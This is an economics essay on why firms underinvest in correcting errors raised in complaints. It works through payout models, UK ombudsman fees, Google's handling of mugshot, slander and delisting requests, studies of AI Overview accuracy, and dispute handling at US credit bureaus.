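Suppose the first employee can pay up to $50, and reaching a manager who can pay in full takes $100 worth of effort. A customer who has lost $120 will take the $50 and stop, because the manager could add only $70. A customer who has lost $400 will carry on for the other $350. The firm never refuses a valid claim, but it pays a loss above $50 in full only when the loss is large enough to make persistence worthwhile. The abstract of *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016) describes such layers as the structure that minimizes payouts for a firm that has to honour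 legitimate complaints.

The model shows that frustrating customers can be profitable, but not how many firms do it on purpose. Zhu told the Star Tribune for *'Your call is important to us'* that he and Dukes had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not measured customer service across industries. Layers of customer service also save expensive staff for difficult cases, so a firm may use them without intending to frustrate anyone.

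This account is compatible with Fornell and Wernerfelt's. A firm has to weigh the payouts it avoids against the customers it loses by annoying them, but when the person harmed is a stranger, it has no business to lose. Under the model, people with severe losses may have a better chance of redress because they have the most reason to persist. But persistence helps only if someone more senior has the authority and the facts to correct the error. TransUnion's staff, for example, repeatedly told Sergio Ramirez that his credit report contained no terrorist alert.

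### Which complaints are worth reading

Whether a firm reads a complaint properly depends on the cost of an expert review (c), the share of complaints that are valid (v), and what a correct reversal is worth to the firm (f) and to the affected person (a). A review pays the firm when

v·f > c,

but it is worth making for society when

v·(f + a) > c.

A hypothetical firm uses software that closes accounts for suspected fraud. Each year 10,000 people complain, and 500 of them are innocent. A review costs $50. Reopening an innocent customer's account brings the firm $500 in future profit and saves the customer $20,000 in lost business. The firm will review a group of complaints only if at least 10 percent are valid, even though the reviews would be worth their cost to society if only 0.25 percent were.

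The firm would lose money by reviewing every complaint, since only 5 percent are valid. So it uses cheap software to pick out the 1,000 most plausible complaints for review and reject the others automatically.

| Complaints | Valid | Cost of review | Gain to the firm | Gain to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that the software picks | 300 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $6 million |
| 9,000 that it rejects | 200 | $450,000 | $100,000 | $4 million |
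| All 10,000 | 500 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $10 million |

The firm makes $100,000 by reviewing the plausible complaints and would lose $350,000 by reviewing the rest, so its staff read only one complaint in ten. A manager could truthfully report that the software is right about 98 percent of the complaints it rejects, but the other 2 percent come from 200 people who lose $20,000 each.

If the firm wants to know why its software accuses innocent people, it can learn a good deal from the 300 valid complaints its reviewers find. The other 200 probably contain much the same information, so the firm has little reason to read them for that purpose.

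A firm has less incentive to review complaints from strangers. Suppose a review costs $50 and correcting an error about a stranger saves the firm only $30 in further correspondence. The firm would lose $20 on each review, even if it knew that every such complaint was valid. A lawyer's letter can change this. If a correction lowers the chance of a $300,000 payment by one percentage point, it saves the firm an average of $3,000, so reviewing such letters is worthwhile even if only one in 50 is justified.

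### The firm's case for saying no

In the example, 95 percent of the complainants did commit fraud. They have every reason to deny it, and complaining takes almost no effort. If the firm reopened every account on request, the 500 innocent customers would get theirs back, but so would 9,500 fraudsters. If each fraudster then did more than about $1,080 of damage, rejecting every complaint would be better for society.

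A generous policy would also attract more false complaints in the following year. Some would come from companies that file in bulk for a share of the proceeds, and some from people who have noticed that complaining gets them concessions. Explaining a refusal in detail can teach a fraudster how to avoid detection next time.

Making it easy to correct statements about people risks erasing true ones. A man convicted of fraud would like a search engine to stop mentioning it, and may well call it a mistake. The people who would have used the information don't know about his request, so they can't object. Credit bureaus make a similar complaint about credit repair firms, which dispute entries in people's files for a fee.

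A provider does not necessarily protect these absent readers either. Deleting a sentence about a private person costs the provider very little, and checking whether the sentence is true costs more. A provider that cares only about its own costs might therefore grant complaints from people who seem likely to make trouble and ignore the rest, without checking which complaints are right.

These considerations don't justify the firm's rule. The example's figures already include fraudsters, and reviewing the 9,000 rejected complaints would still bring customers $4 million at a cost of $450,000. The firm's argument becomes decisive only when valid complaints are much rarer. If only 10 of the 9,000 were valid, the review would cost more than its total benefit to everyone.

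### Whom hassle deters

Firms can defend tiresome procedures as a way to filter out invalid complaints. Suppose a valid complaint has an 80 percent chance of winning $1,000 and an invalid one has a 10 percent chance. If complaining takes $200 worth of effort, only people with valid complaints will go ahead.

Laborious complaint forms screen out invalid complaints only if they are about equally burdensome for everyone. A claims company that reuses one letter might spend $20 on each complaint, so it will file the invalid ones too. For someone who is ill, has just lost a job or struggles with written English, the same forms might take $900 worth of effort, which is more than a valid complaint is worth, so that person won't file one.

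A person who has lost $200,000 will put far more effort into a complaint, but only if it has some chance of success. If the firm is known to reject nearly all complaints and the chance of winning is 0.4 percent, the complaint has an expected value of $800, so a process that takes $900 worth of effort will deter this person as well.

Evidence on who gives up is scarce because people who never complain leave no record. England's Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, found poor service in 72 percent of the complaints it investigated to an outcome in 2025–26 (Rose, 2026, *'Polluter pays' means profession set to pay less for LeO*). Clients normally have to complain to the lawyer first, so these were mostly people who had persisted. This suggests that persistent complainants are usually right, at least about lawyers, but we can't infer from it how many of those who gave up were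 right too.

A fee might filter complaints better than hassle does, because a claims company can't avoid a fee by reusing a letter. In April 2025 the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms out of court, began charging professional representatives up to £250 for each complaint after their tenth in a year, with £175 back if the complaint succeeded. The share of the service's cases brought by representatives of all kinds, including relatives, fell from 45 percent in April to June 2025 to 10 percent a year later, according to International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter* (2026).

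The charge probably doesn't explain all of that fall, because it already applied in the earlier quarter, when disputes over car finance commissions pushed up the number of complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service says in *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget* (2026) that represented complaints now arrive with better evidence, which would mean that the charge has discouraged careless filing. Some consumer groups worry that vulnerable people have lost help they needed, and a fall in complaints is consistent with both views.

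### AI on both sides

AI makes complaints much easier to write. A chatbot can turn an hour of form-filling into a few minutes for an exhausted person, but it helps bulk filers at least as much. If complaining takes almost no effort, hassle no longer filters complaints, and firms may respond by adding steps that software cannot easily perform, such as a telephone call or an identity check.

Complaints to ombudsmen are rising. New complaints to the Legal Ombudsman rose by 37 percent in 2025–26. It expects about 21,200 in 2027–28, roughly double the number three years earlier, but can resolve only about 15,500 a year. The Financial Ombudsman Service had budgeted for 199,000 complaints in the whole year and received 110,500 between April and September 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026). It expects 273,100 in 2027–28,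 according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (December 2026).

It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. When the Financial Ombudsman Service consulted on its budget, firms and consumer groups repeatedly said that AI was affecting the number and complexity of complaints, but this is opinion, and car finance disputes have moved the service's totals up and down for years. A rise could also come from valid complaints. If most people with a good case against their lawyer used to stay silent, a tool that helped them write would produce the same increase.

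AI can also make complaints cheaper to answer, which could help people whose complaints the firm in the example now rejects unread. If an AI reviewer were as good as the expert and cost $5 a complaint, reviewing the 9,000 complaints would cost the firm $45,000 and bring in $100,000, so the firm would review them out of self-interest.

Now suppose that AI also multiplies the invalid complaints in that group by ten. The firm would have to pay $441,000 to find the same 200 innocent customers, so it would go back to rejecting every complaint in that group, although the $4 million gain to customers would still far exceed the cost. The outcome depends on whether AI cuts the cost of checking faster than it adds invalid complaints. Checking may be harder to automate than writing a courteous refusal, because a reviewer often needs evidence that is not in the complaint, such as a court record or a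 date of birth.

### Deadlines and reasons

If a firm loses nothing by ignoring a complaint, it has little reason to answer. Charging firms for missing a deadline gives them one. For example, the Legal Ombudsman plans to charge lawyers an extra £400 if they fail to give a client a final response within eight weeks, unless circumstances made that impossible.

A firm can meet a deadline most quickly by rejecting the complaint, so a deadline works better if the firm must also give reasons. If the law had required TransUnion to set out its evidence against Ramirez, an employee would have had to write down that he was born in 1976 and that one of his supposed matches was born in 1951. The employee would probably have noticed the discrepancy, and Ramirez would certainly have noticed it when he read the explanation.

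A language model can now produce plausible reasons for almost any decision at negligible cost. A duty to give reasons would therefore achieve little if a firm could satisfy it with a paragraph of general explanation. The duty would have to require facts the complainant can check, such as the record the firm relied on or the rule it thinks the complainant broke.

### A fee whoever wins

The Financial Ombudsman Service charges the firm for each case, and the consumer pays nothing. In 2026/27 the fee is usually £680 whether the firm wins or loses, but it falls to £500 if the firm wins a case brought by a professional representative. An annual allowance of £2,000 covers the fees for nearly three cases. An average case costs the service about £991, and a levy on the whole industry makes up most of the difference.

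The fee gives a firm a reason to settle valid complaints before they reach the ombudsman. Suppose the firm in the example faced a fee of $900, roughly the British amount, and that half of the innocent customers it rejected went to an ombudsman. Each correct reversal would then save it an average of $450 in fees on top of the $500 in profit. The firm would review any group of complaints in which at least 5.3 percent were valid, down from 10 percent. It still wouldn't review the 9,000 complaints, of which only 2.2 percent are valid, unless the fee reached about $3,500.

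A firm that must pay a fee even when it wins also has a reason to settle false complaints. It would rather pay $300 to someone with no case than a $900 fee. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, reported that larger firms feared having to settle too early for this reason, and the Law Society has raised the same objection to the Legal Ombudsman's plans. An information provider would have an even stronger reason to give in, because deleting a true statement costs it almost nothing. It might delete whatever anyone threatened to take to an ombudsman.

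Charging only the firms that lose would remove this temptation but create another, because the ombudsman would then earn more by finding against firms. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Evolving our funding model* (2025) includes the principle that fees should give the service no incentive to reach a particular outcome. Its charges for cases brought by a representative meet this principle, because the service collects £760 whatever the outcome. If the firm loses, it pays £680 and the representative pays £80; if it wins, it pays £500 and the representative pays £260.

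The Legal Ombudsman currently charges a lawyer £400 only if the complaint goes against the lawyer and the lawyer did not take all reasonable steps to resolve it. Under its new plan, every accepted case carries a fee unless the lawyer wins and has taken those steps. The fee is £200 for an early resolution, £750 after an investigation and £1,500 after a final decision. A lawyer who is confident of meeting both conditions has no reason to pay off a bad complaint to avoid the fee, though one who is unsure still might.

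The Financial Ombudsman Service also wants to charge firms fees that rise with each stage of a complaint, possibly from 2027/28. Some firms worried that these fees could be "weaponised" against them by complainants who insist on a final decision. The service therefore proposed to charge no more for a final decision than for a case that ends after its caseworker's provisional view.

Nobody seems to have measured whether case fees make firms handle complaints better. Seven in ten of the businesses that customers complained about in 2024/25 paid no fee, and about 100 businesses account for over 80 percent of the caseload, so any effect must come mainly from large firms. The service cut its fee from £750 to £650 in 2024. This might have shown whether firms became less careful, but car finance disputes distorted the totals in the following years.

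An ombudsman can also serve people who aren't customers. The British service accepts complaints from people whom a lender is chasing for a debt, which could include someone who never borrowed the money. But for rare concentrated harms, the fee would matter very little. In the example of the AI provider, 20 of the 100 people harmed each year can trace the error, and if all 20 went to an ombudsman, the provider would pay $18,000 in fees. If the ombudsman could also award each of them their $200,000 loss, the provider would pay another $4 million.

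## Evidence from search engines

Google runs much the same search engine in the United States and Europe, but under different laws on harm to strangers. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects it from liability for pages that other people write, so it usually shields people from such pages by choice. In Europe, people have been able to demand since 2014 that it hide certain pages. Comparing the two is a rough test of how much a legal duty adds to what Google does voluntarily.

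### Mugshot sites

By 2013, several American websites were copying arrest photographs and details from government sites, often for arrests that had never led to a trial. Their pages ranked high in searches for the names of the people arrested. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Launches Fix To Stop Mugshot Sites From Ranking*, the sites charged between $30 and $400 to remove a page, and a person might have to pay several of them.

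When The New York Times asked Google about mugshot sites, a spokesman answered that "with very narrow exceptions, we take down as little as possible from search". Two days later he wrote that engineers had been working on the problem for months. The resulting change pushed whole mugshot sites down the rankings. Search Engine Roundtable dates it to 3 October 2013, three days before the date on the Times article.

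Google therefore acted quickly and without a legal duty, but the newspaper may have had less influence than the timing suggests. The spokesman had not known about the engineers' work. Matt Cutts, who ran Google's efforts against search spam, said "a major spark" had been an article by Jonathan Hochman on a trade website that February. Few members of the public would have read it, so it probably worked by alerting engineers to a defect rather than by embarrassing the company. The Times may have hurried the launch, and Columbia Journalism Review reported that MasterCard and PayPal promised to stop serving the sites after the newspaper contacted them.

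Early checks of the ranking change gave mixed results. A search for Maxwell Birnbaum, whom the Times had profiled, still returned mugshots.com first. Hochman said his private test data showed the change was working. Search Engine Journal's *Is the Mugshot Industry Really Dead & Buried?* found that the photograph of Janese Trimaldi, who was also in the Times article, had fallen from the first page of results to somewhere between the tenth and twelfth pages. It returned to the first page if the searcher added "mugshot", and it remained at the top on Bing. The writer worked for a firm that sold help with removing such records, so she had a reason to conclude that the problem remained.

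Lawmakers targeted the sites themselves. An article submitted to the North Dakota Legislature (2021) reported that 18 states had laws that banned removal fees, restricted the supply of photographs or required accuracy. The law professor Eumi Lee said of these laws, "They haven't worked". One change to Google's rankings probably did more for Trimaldi than these laws did.

### Slander sites and "known victims"

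A similar business grew up around anonymous accusations, on sites with names like BadGirlReport.date. Google already had a policy for sites that demand payment to remove content. According to Google's *Improving Search to better protect people from harassment*, people had been able since 2018 to ask it to remove pages about them on these sites from its results. Google also treated these removals as a reason to rank the whole site lower.

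Removal takes a page out of the search results, while demotion ranks it lower, where fewer people look. Either way, the page stays on the web. For each removal, the affected person has to find the page and ask. Demoting a site protects everyone it names, including people who never learn that it exists. But demotion needs other pages to rank higher, so it probably helps least when there is little else about a person online. A site's owner can also start again under a new name.

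Repeat victims suffered most from these gaps, because an attacker could post the same accusation on one site after another. In June 2021, within months of a series of Times articles about the slander business, Google announced a third approach. Once someone asks for removal from one predatory site, Google automatically lowers similar sites in searches for that person's name. Hill and Wakabayashi (2021), in *Google seeks to break vicious cycle of online slander*, reported that Google calls these people "known victims", and they described the changes as a response to the Times articles. Google had already used a similar method for people whose nude photographs were published without their consent.

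A single request now protected a person against a whole class of sites, but only after that person had found the first one. *Google demotes libelous content in search through its predatory sites algorithms* reports that Google told Search Engine Land it would look at extending the protection beyond known victims. In the early results Southern described, the slander had disappeared from the first page in some cases, and in others only content from a newly launched site remained.

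These episodes count against the simplest version of the underinvestment argument. Google faced little liability and often had no relationship with the people harmed, yet it changed the system instead of correcting one complaint at a time. But the changes also suited its customers, because copied arrest records and anonymous abuse are poor search results, and ranking them lower improved the product. An accurate news report of a charge that prosecutors later dropped is a harder case, because many searchers would want to read it.

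### Delisting in Europe

*Google Spain* (2014), a case before the European Union's top court, began when a Spaniard complained about old newspaper notices of his debts. According to Fortune (2018), the court ruled that Google must, on request, remove a link from the results for a person's name if the information is "inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive".

Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* describes the procedure. The applicant fills in a web form, and Google checks four things:

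1. whether the request contains enough information to decide;
2. whether the applicant has a connection to a European country;
3. whether the page names the applicant and appears in a search for that name;
4. whether the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, and whether the public has an interest in finding it.

The applicant does not have to prove financial loss. Google tends to grant requests about spent convictions, acquittals and accusations that a court has found false. It often refuses when a page concerns someone's professional life or public office.

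Software sorts the requests and decides some of the straightforward ones. Google's staff and contractors handle the rest, and pass difficult cases to senior staff and lawyers. An applicant who loses can ask the national data protection authority to review the decision. Because Google pays for the first decision and the public pays for the review, even a claim far too small for a lawyer to take is worth making.

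Fortune reported that, according to Google's transparency report, the company had received 655,000 requests to remove almost 2.5 million links by February 2018 and had removed 43.4 percent of those links, or about 1.1 million. Zee Business' *FB, X & YouTube pages most delisted from Google Search* gives a later count by the cybersecurity firm Surfshark of over 5.6 million pages in eight years, with about half of the requests granted. If each of the first 655,000 requests took $50 worth of staff time, Google spent about $9 million a year on them.

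In October 2026 a Milan court ruled for members of Algopolio, an Italian digital rights association, in a case about how Google handles "right to be forgotten" requests. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reports that the court found Google's overly standardised, automated replies did not satisfy the GDPR. Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google di modificare* (2026) reports that Google has until 15 November to let applicants submit documents and to explain refusals in terms they can understand. Google told Sky TG24 for *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) that it would appeal and that dedicated teams examine every case meticulously. Someone whom Google's results confuse with a namesake may be able to settle the question by submitting a birth certificate.

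### Does Google hide too much?

Like an ombudsman's fee, a duty to delist could tempt a firm to grant almost every request, even requests to hide accurate and useful pages. Google didn't do this, since it refused to delist more than half of the links in the early years. It may value complete results, fear that easy approval would attract more requests, or expect few applicants to appeal. But we can't tell from the refusal rate whether it hid the right pages.

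Professional applicants seem to do well. In a study for Google of 3.2 million links over five years, Donnelly, Ketover and colleagues found that 1,000 requesters made 16 percent of the requests. In an earlier count in Search Engine Land, the top 1,000, mostly law firms and reputation agencies, accounted for 14.6 percent of requests but 20.8 percent of delistings. They got about one and a half times as many links hidden per request as other applicants did. They may have listed more links at a time or known which arguments succeed.

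Publishers are well placed to notice a bad delisting decision, and Google lets them ask for a second review. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024) reported in February that Google's notices no longer identified the delisted page. A publisher can hardly defend an article without knowing which one was delisted. No outside audit seems to have measured how many delisted pages the public had good reason to find, so the objection remains plausible but unproven. Delisting also does less damage than deletion, because the page still appears in searches that don't include the person's name.

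### How often AI Overviews are wrong

An AI Overview raises a different problem, because the harmful sentence may not exist on any web page. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American queries through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7 percent of all queries and for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages.

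| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The cited pages support the claim | 89.0% |
| The cited pages do not address it | 7.0% |
| The cited pages contradict it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |

Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, and their agreed labels matched 98 of the verdicts. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so there was roughly one contradicted claim for every three overviews.

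Oumi, whose test for The New York Times put accuracy at 91 percent in February 2026, found much weaker sourcing than Xu and colleagues did. Only 39 percent of the overviews were both correct and fully supported, and the sources backed 67 percent of individual claims. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Oumi compared claims with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. Oumi's questions were also chosen to be hard. Google objected that the question set contained errors, but Oumi replied that Google's models score within about three percentage points of the same result on a version that Google had corrected. The Decoder noted that the test did not establish whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results.

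Search Engine Land calculated from Oumi's figure that tens of millions of answers an hour might be wrong. This estimate assumes that an overview appears on all of Google's five trillion yearly searches. If overviews appear on 13.7 percent of them, the number falls to about seven million an hour. Even this lower estimate is rough, because neither trivia questions nor trending queries are typical of what people search for.

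Neither study measured false statements about private people. Just over half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sports, and a private person's name rarely trends. Checking claims against sources can also miss a false match like the one about MacIsaac.

Even if none of the 7,583 overviews had wrongly called anyone a criminal, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,500, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With some 685 billion overviews a year, that rate would produce up to 270 million false accusations annually. The real number is surely far smaller, but showing that would require a test aimed at people's names.

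### Correcting an overview

A private person who finds a false overview can use the same feedback button as any other searcher. Google's European delisting procedure doesn't suit overviews well, because it hides existing pages one at a time and an overview has no web address of its own. Delisting the cited articles may not be possible either, because they may be accurate reports about somebody else. The policy on predatory sites helps only if such a site is the source. Companies have even fewer options, since they usually have no right to delisting under data protection law, according to Google's *Right to be forgotten overview*.

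Website owners can keep a page out of overviews by adding instructions to its code. During the weeks that Xu and colleagues studied, the same instructions also affected how pages appeared in ordinary search. A person described in an overview has no such control, but might persuade a newspaper to add an age or first name that distinguishes them from a namesake. They can also complain to a data protection authority or send a lawyer's letter, although when the Munich publishers emailed Google a warning, Google referred them to an online form.

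Google also has a less precise option, because it decides which searches get an overview. It says it limits overviews on sensitive subjects. In the study by Xu and colleagues, they appeared for only 7.5 percent of political queries, compared with 47.9 percent of questions beginning with "who". Google already has the technology to withhold overviews from searches that combine a private person's name with a crime and show only the links, though searchers would lose some convenience.

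### Law, publicity and cost

Law best explains why a European can get an individual page hidden from Google's search results and an American usually cannot. Google uses the same software in both places, and hiding a link in both would cost hardly more than hiding it in one. Yet it delists pages only on its European sites and for searchers in the applicant's country. When France's privacy regulator told Google in 2015 to delist worldwide, Google appealed, and the EU's top court ruled in its favor in 2019. Google may sincerely believe that Americans should be able to find those pages, so its refusal to go further doesn't prove indifference. But without the law, it probably would not have removed most of the more than one million links it had delisted by 2018.

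Publicity seems to have influenced when Google changed its American rankings, sometimes by informing engineers of a problem. Journalists identified whole classes of abusive sites, which a general fix could address. This did not help a person with one damaging page on a respectable website. Cost also helped determine which fixes Google was willing to make. A ranking change takes engineers' time only once, and in these cases it removed pages that most searchers did not want.

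A duty modelled on European delisting would therefore do more for the person who complains than for the next person at risk. In the invented example, reviewing requests from the 20 people a year who trace the error would add only $1,000 to the $20,000 cost of suppressing the false statements. That would give the provider little more reason to make the $5 million fix, and the other 80 people, who don't trace the error, would have nothing to report.

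## Evidence from credit reporting

American credit bureaus have had to investigate errors that individuals report since the 1970s, decades before a European court made Google consider delisting requests. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, relied on that duty in 2025. According to ProPublica (2026), her credit score fell by about 85 points because her credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed the debt twice with the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and then complained to a federal agency. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the dispute came from her. She sued all three bureaus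 in January 2026.

### Lenders are the customers

A credit report records how someone has borrowed and repaid money. Credit bureaus compile the reports from information supplied by banks, card companies and debt collectors, and sell them to lenders, who use them to decide whom to lend to. *Automated Injustice* (Wu, 2009), a report for the American advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, points out that the firms supplying the data also provide the bureaus' revenue, while a dispute from an individual is only an expense. People cannot opt out of having a report, and they cannot switch to a more careful bureau because the lender decides whose report to buy.

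Lenders want accurate reports, but some errors cost them much more than others. Suppose a lender earns $500 on a good loan and loses $10,000 on a bad one. If a report leaves out a real debt, the lender may lose $10,000. If the report includes a stranger's debt, the lender turns away a good borrower and misses out on $500. A bureau serving such lenders will prefer a loose matching rule, which puts some debts in the wrong person's file, to a strict one, which leaves some debts out.

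That would help to explain what Wu calls mixed files, such as a report on John G. Jones that lists John J. Jones's debts. She found that the bureaus' computers matched records too loosely even when they had Social Security numbers to compare. Kenneth Baker, a Virginian who had always paid his bills, spent about a year trying to get a mortgage while his file contained another Kenneth Baker's debts. He sent the bureaus several disputes and hired lawyers to write more. Baker died by suicide in March 2006, and his estate sued Experian.

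### How common the errors are

The best measurement of credit report errors comes from a study the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, published in December 2012. Its researchers helped 1,001 people, whose credit scores resembled those of the population, review their reports from all three bureaus and dispute any error that might matter. About one in five participants had an error that a bureau then corrected. For about one in twenty participants, the corrections raised their score enough to move them into a better risk category, where loans usually cost less.

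These figures include an error only if a bureau changed the report, so they miss valid disputes that the bureaus rejected. They may also include some accurate entries that a lender failed to confirm. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on this scale with the same method, so the latest comparable results are 14 years old.

The industry had earlier put the share of inaccurate reports below 3 percent, but Wu explains that it counted a report as inaccurate only if the person had been refused credit, asked for the report, disputed it, and got the refusal reversed. This left out anyone who paid a higher interest rate or never complained. In a pilot for the FTC study, three of the 30 participants had errors that would probably have affected their scores. Only one of the three disputed them successfully, even with a consultant's help. Another, a single mother of twins, did not find the time to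 try.

Wu counted over 200 million Americans with credit reports, so the FTC's rate of one in twenty would mean about ten million people with serious errors. Most of them probably paid somewhat more for a loan, and far fewer suffered losses like Sheppard's or Baker's. Errors this common should be easier for a firm to find and for a regulator to notice than a chatbot's occasional false accusation.

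### From a letter to a three-digit code

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, sued Experian in January 2025 over how it handles disputes. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) sets out the usual procedure:

1. The person disputes an entry by post, by telephone or online, and can send documents as evidence.
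2. A worker at the bureau decides whether the documents settle the matter. In a minority of cases they do, and the bureau corrects the file itself.
3. Otherwise, the bureau has five business days to notify the lender. It sends a one-page electronic form that identifies the person and the account and gives the reason for the dispute as a three-digit code. It can add a short description and attach the documents.
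4. The lender reviews the form and replies with a two-digit code, which indicates whether the entry is accurate or the bureau should change or delete it.
5. The bureau normally has to finish within 30 days. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it could not verify, and send the person the result within another five business days.

The form is usually the only communication between the bureau and the lender, so a badly chosen code can decide the outcome. Suppose a borrower settles a $5,000 debt for $3,000, but the lender keeps reporting the other $2,000 as overdue. According to the CFPB, the closest option on Experian's website is "Account paid in full". Experian turns that into code 106, which means only that the person disputes the account's status or history. The lender's clerk may then look up the account, find the same $2,000 and confirm it. Experian's staff use a separate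 code for settled debts when disputes arrive by post or telephone.

Wu describes investigations in which the lender only compares the form with the record the person is disputing. The bureau then adopts the lender's answer, so nobody examines the evidence. The CFPB alleges that Experian even accepted answers that could not be right, such as an overdue balance larger than the whole debt. The agency argues that Experian could have settled many disputes by consulting cheap and reliable sources such as bankruptcy court records. Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

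Deleted errors can also reappear. A lender may delete a disputed debt and then sell the account to a debt collector, which reports it again under its own name. The CFPB alleges that Experian blocks only the original lender from reporting the debt again. Checking new entries against deleted ones by original lender and date of first missed payment could catch many of these reappearances. This would fix the root cause of this class of error instead of deleting the entries again case by case.

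### Fifty-seven cents a letter

Wu reported in 2009 that one bureau had cut its dispute contractor's fee to $0.57 per letter. Even if the contractor spent the whole fee on wages of $5 an hour, it would pay for less than seven minutes of work. That is enough time to read a short letter and pick a code, but seldom enough to call a lender or look up a court record.

According to ProPublica, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes in 2021. The disputes covered 38 million entries, or about 222,000 per worker. If the workers had handled every entry themselves and each worked 2,000 hours that year, they would have spent an average of about 32 seconds on each entry. Software probably dealt with many of the entries, so the workers may have had longer for the rest. TransUnion told ProPublica that it had since added staff but would not say how many.

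The CFPB (2025) found that Equifax processed about 765,000 disputes a month. Spending another $10 to check each one more carefully would cost roughly $92 million a year. If a false entry costs the affected person $2,000 on average, the extra spending is worthwhile for society if it corrects at least one more error in every 200 disputes. Equifax would receive almost none of that benefit, because the people who benefit don't pay Equifax.

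In January 2025 Equifax agreed to a consent order, a binding settlement with the CFPB. The agency had found that Equifax's flawed dispute procedures since at least October 2017 had left wrong information in people's files, harming millions. According to the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the company had deferred too much to lenders. Equifax paid a $15 million penalty, which would cover only about two months of the extra checking. The order's other terms probably matter more, since they require Equifax to improve its dispute process and comply for five years.

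### Relief after the enforcement cuts

People can also complain about a bureau to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and publishes how the company closed it. A company's relief rate is the share of complaints it closes with some remedy, which for a credit bureau usually means changing the report. In February 2025 Russell Vought, a White House official, took control of the CFPB and quickly ordered it to stop nearly all its work. ProPublica compared what the three bureaus did next.

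| Bureau | Federal action | Relief rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Consent order from January 2025 | No similar fall |
| Experian | Lawsuit filed in January 2025 and still active | From nearly 20% in 2024 to under 1% in 2025 |
| TransUnion | CFPB approved a case in 2024 but never brought it, and dropped another in February 2025 | Steady for years, then roughly halved between summer and October 2025 |

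This resembles an experiment, because a political decision weakened the regulator for all three firms just after one of them had come under a binding order. The obvious interpretation is that bureaus correct more reports when they expect to be punished otherwise. Wu, who still works at the National Consumer Law Center, told ProPublica that the bureaus make an effort only because of "a lawsuit or a regulator".

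Experian fits this interpretation less well than the other two bureaus. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to let the CFPB pause its case against Experian, as Law360 reported, so the company was still defending the lawsuit in the year its relief rate fell below 1 percent. TransUnion faced weaker formal pressure than Experian but cut relief by less. Experian may have expected the agency's new leaders to settle cheaply. It may also have reasoned that granting relief on new complaints would not reduce what it might owe for old disputes.

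### Credit repair firms, bots and labels

The bureaus blame the quality of the complaints, saying that many come from credit repair firms. Experian told ProPublica that some of these firms mislead customers into thinking that accurate entries can be removed, and that it investigates all legitimate complaints. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) says complaints of all kinds rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. Of the 2025 complaints, 5.1 million concerned the three bureaus. The report lists credit repair firms, social media advice and AI agents among the possible causes of the increase.

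If every additional complaint were invalid, doubling the total would halve the relief rate even if the bureaus treated valid complaints as before. That could account for TransUnion's whole decline. The timing also fits, since *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, reports that monthly complaints about credit reporting peaked in October 2025. But invalid complaints would have had to increase Experian's total about twentyfold to account for its whole decline. Equifax probably received a similar influx of complaints to the other two bureaus, because the CFPB's form lets people complain about up to four companies at once.

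The strongest evidence against the simple account is a CFPB statement of 24 June 2026. The three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. If complaints about the bureaus grew as fast as complaints in general, their combined relief rate fell by only about a fifth, and the number of people who got a correction may well have risen. Nobody seems to have checked whether the bureaus granted the right complaints, so some of those corrections may have removed true debts from credit reports.

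According to the same statement, companies used different definitions of relief. If people complained about each bureau equally often, Equifax and TransUnion must have recorded relief in around 60 percent of cases in 2025, while Experian recorded it in under 1 percent. Differences in the quality of complaints can hardly explain such a gap. According to the CFPB's annual report, companies' most common categorization error was to record an explanation when the person had received relief. Experian could therefore have corrected reports without recording the corrections as relief. A change in how Experian labeled corrections would explain why its recorded relief suddenly fell to almost nothing, but no evidence of such a change has emerged, and Experian did not answer ProPublica's questions about the decline.

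TransUnion said it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to an internal channel. The results are not public, so some of these people may have received help that the data don't show. The public database also omits about 469,800 complaints that companies returned in 2025 because they suspected fraud. A single bureau, which the CFPB did not name, made more than 90 percent of these returns. Leaving out unsuccessful complaints makes a bureau's relief rate look higher, so the omission cannot explain the fall in Experian's rate, but it does hide some of the people who were turned away.

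The Equifax order does not specifically mention complaints that come through the CFPB, but it covers disputes, and the bureaus generally treat complaints about wrong information as disputes. Equifax had about a year to make many of the changes, so its steady record in 2025 may be due more to caution under supervision than to the reforms. With only three firms to compare, some other difference between Equifax and the other two could also explain that record.

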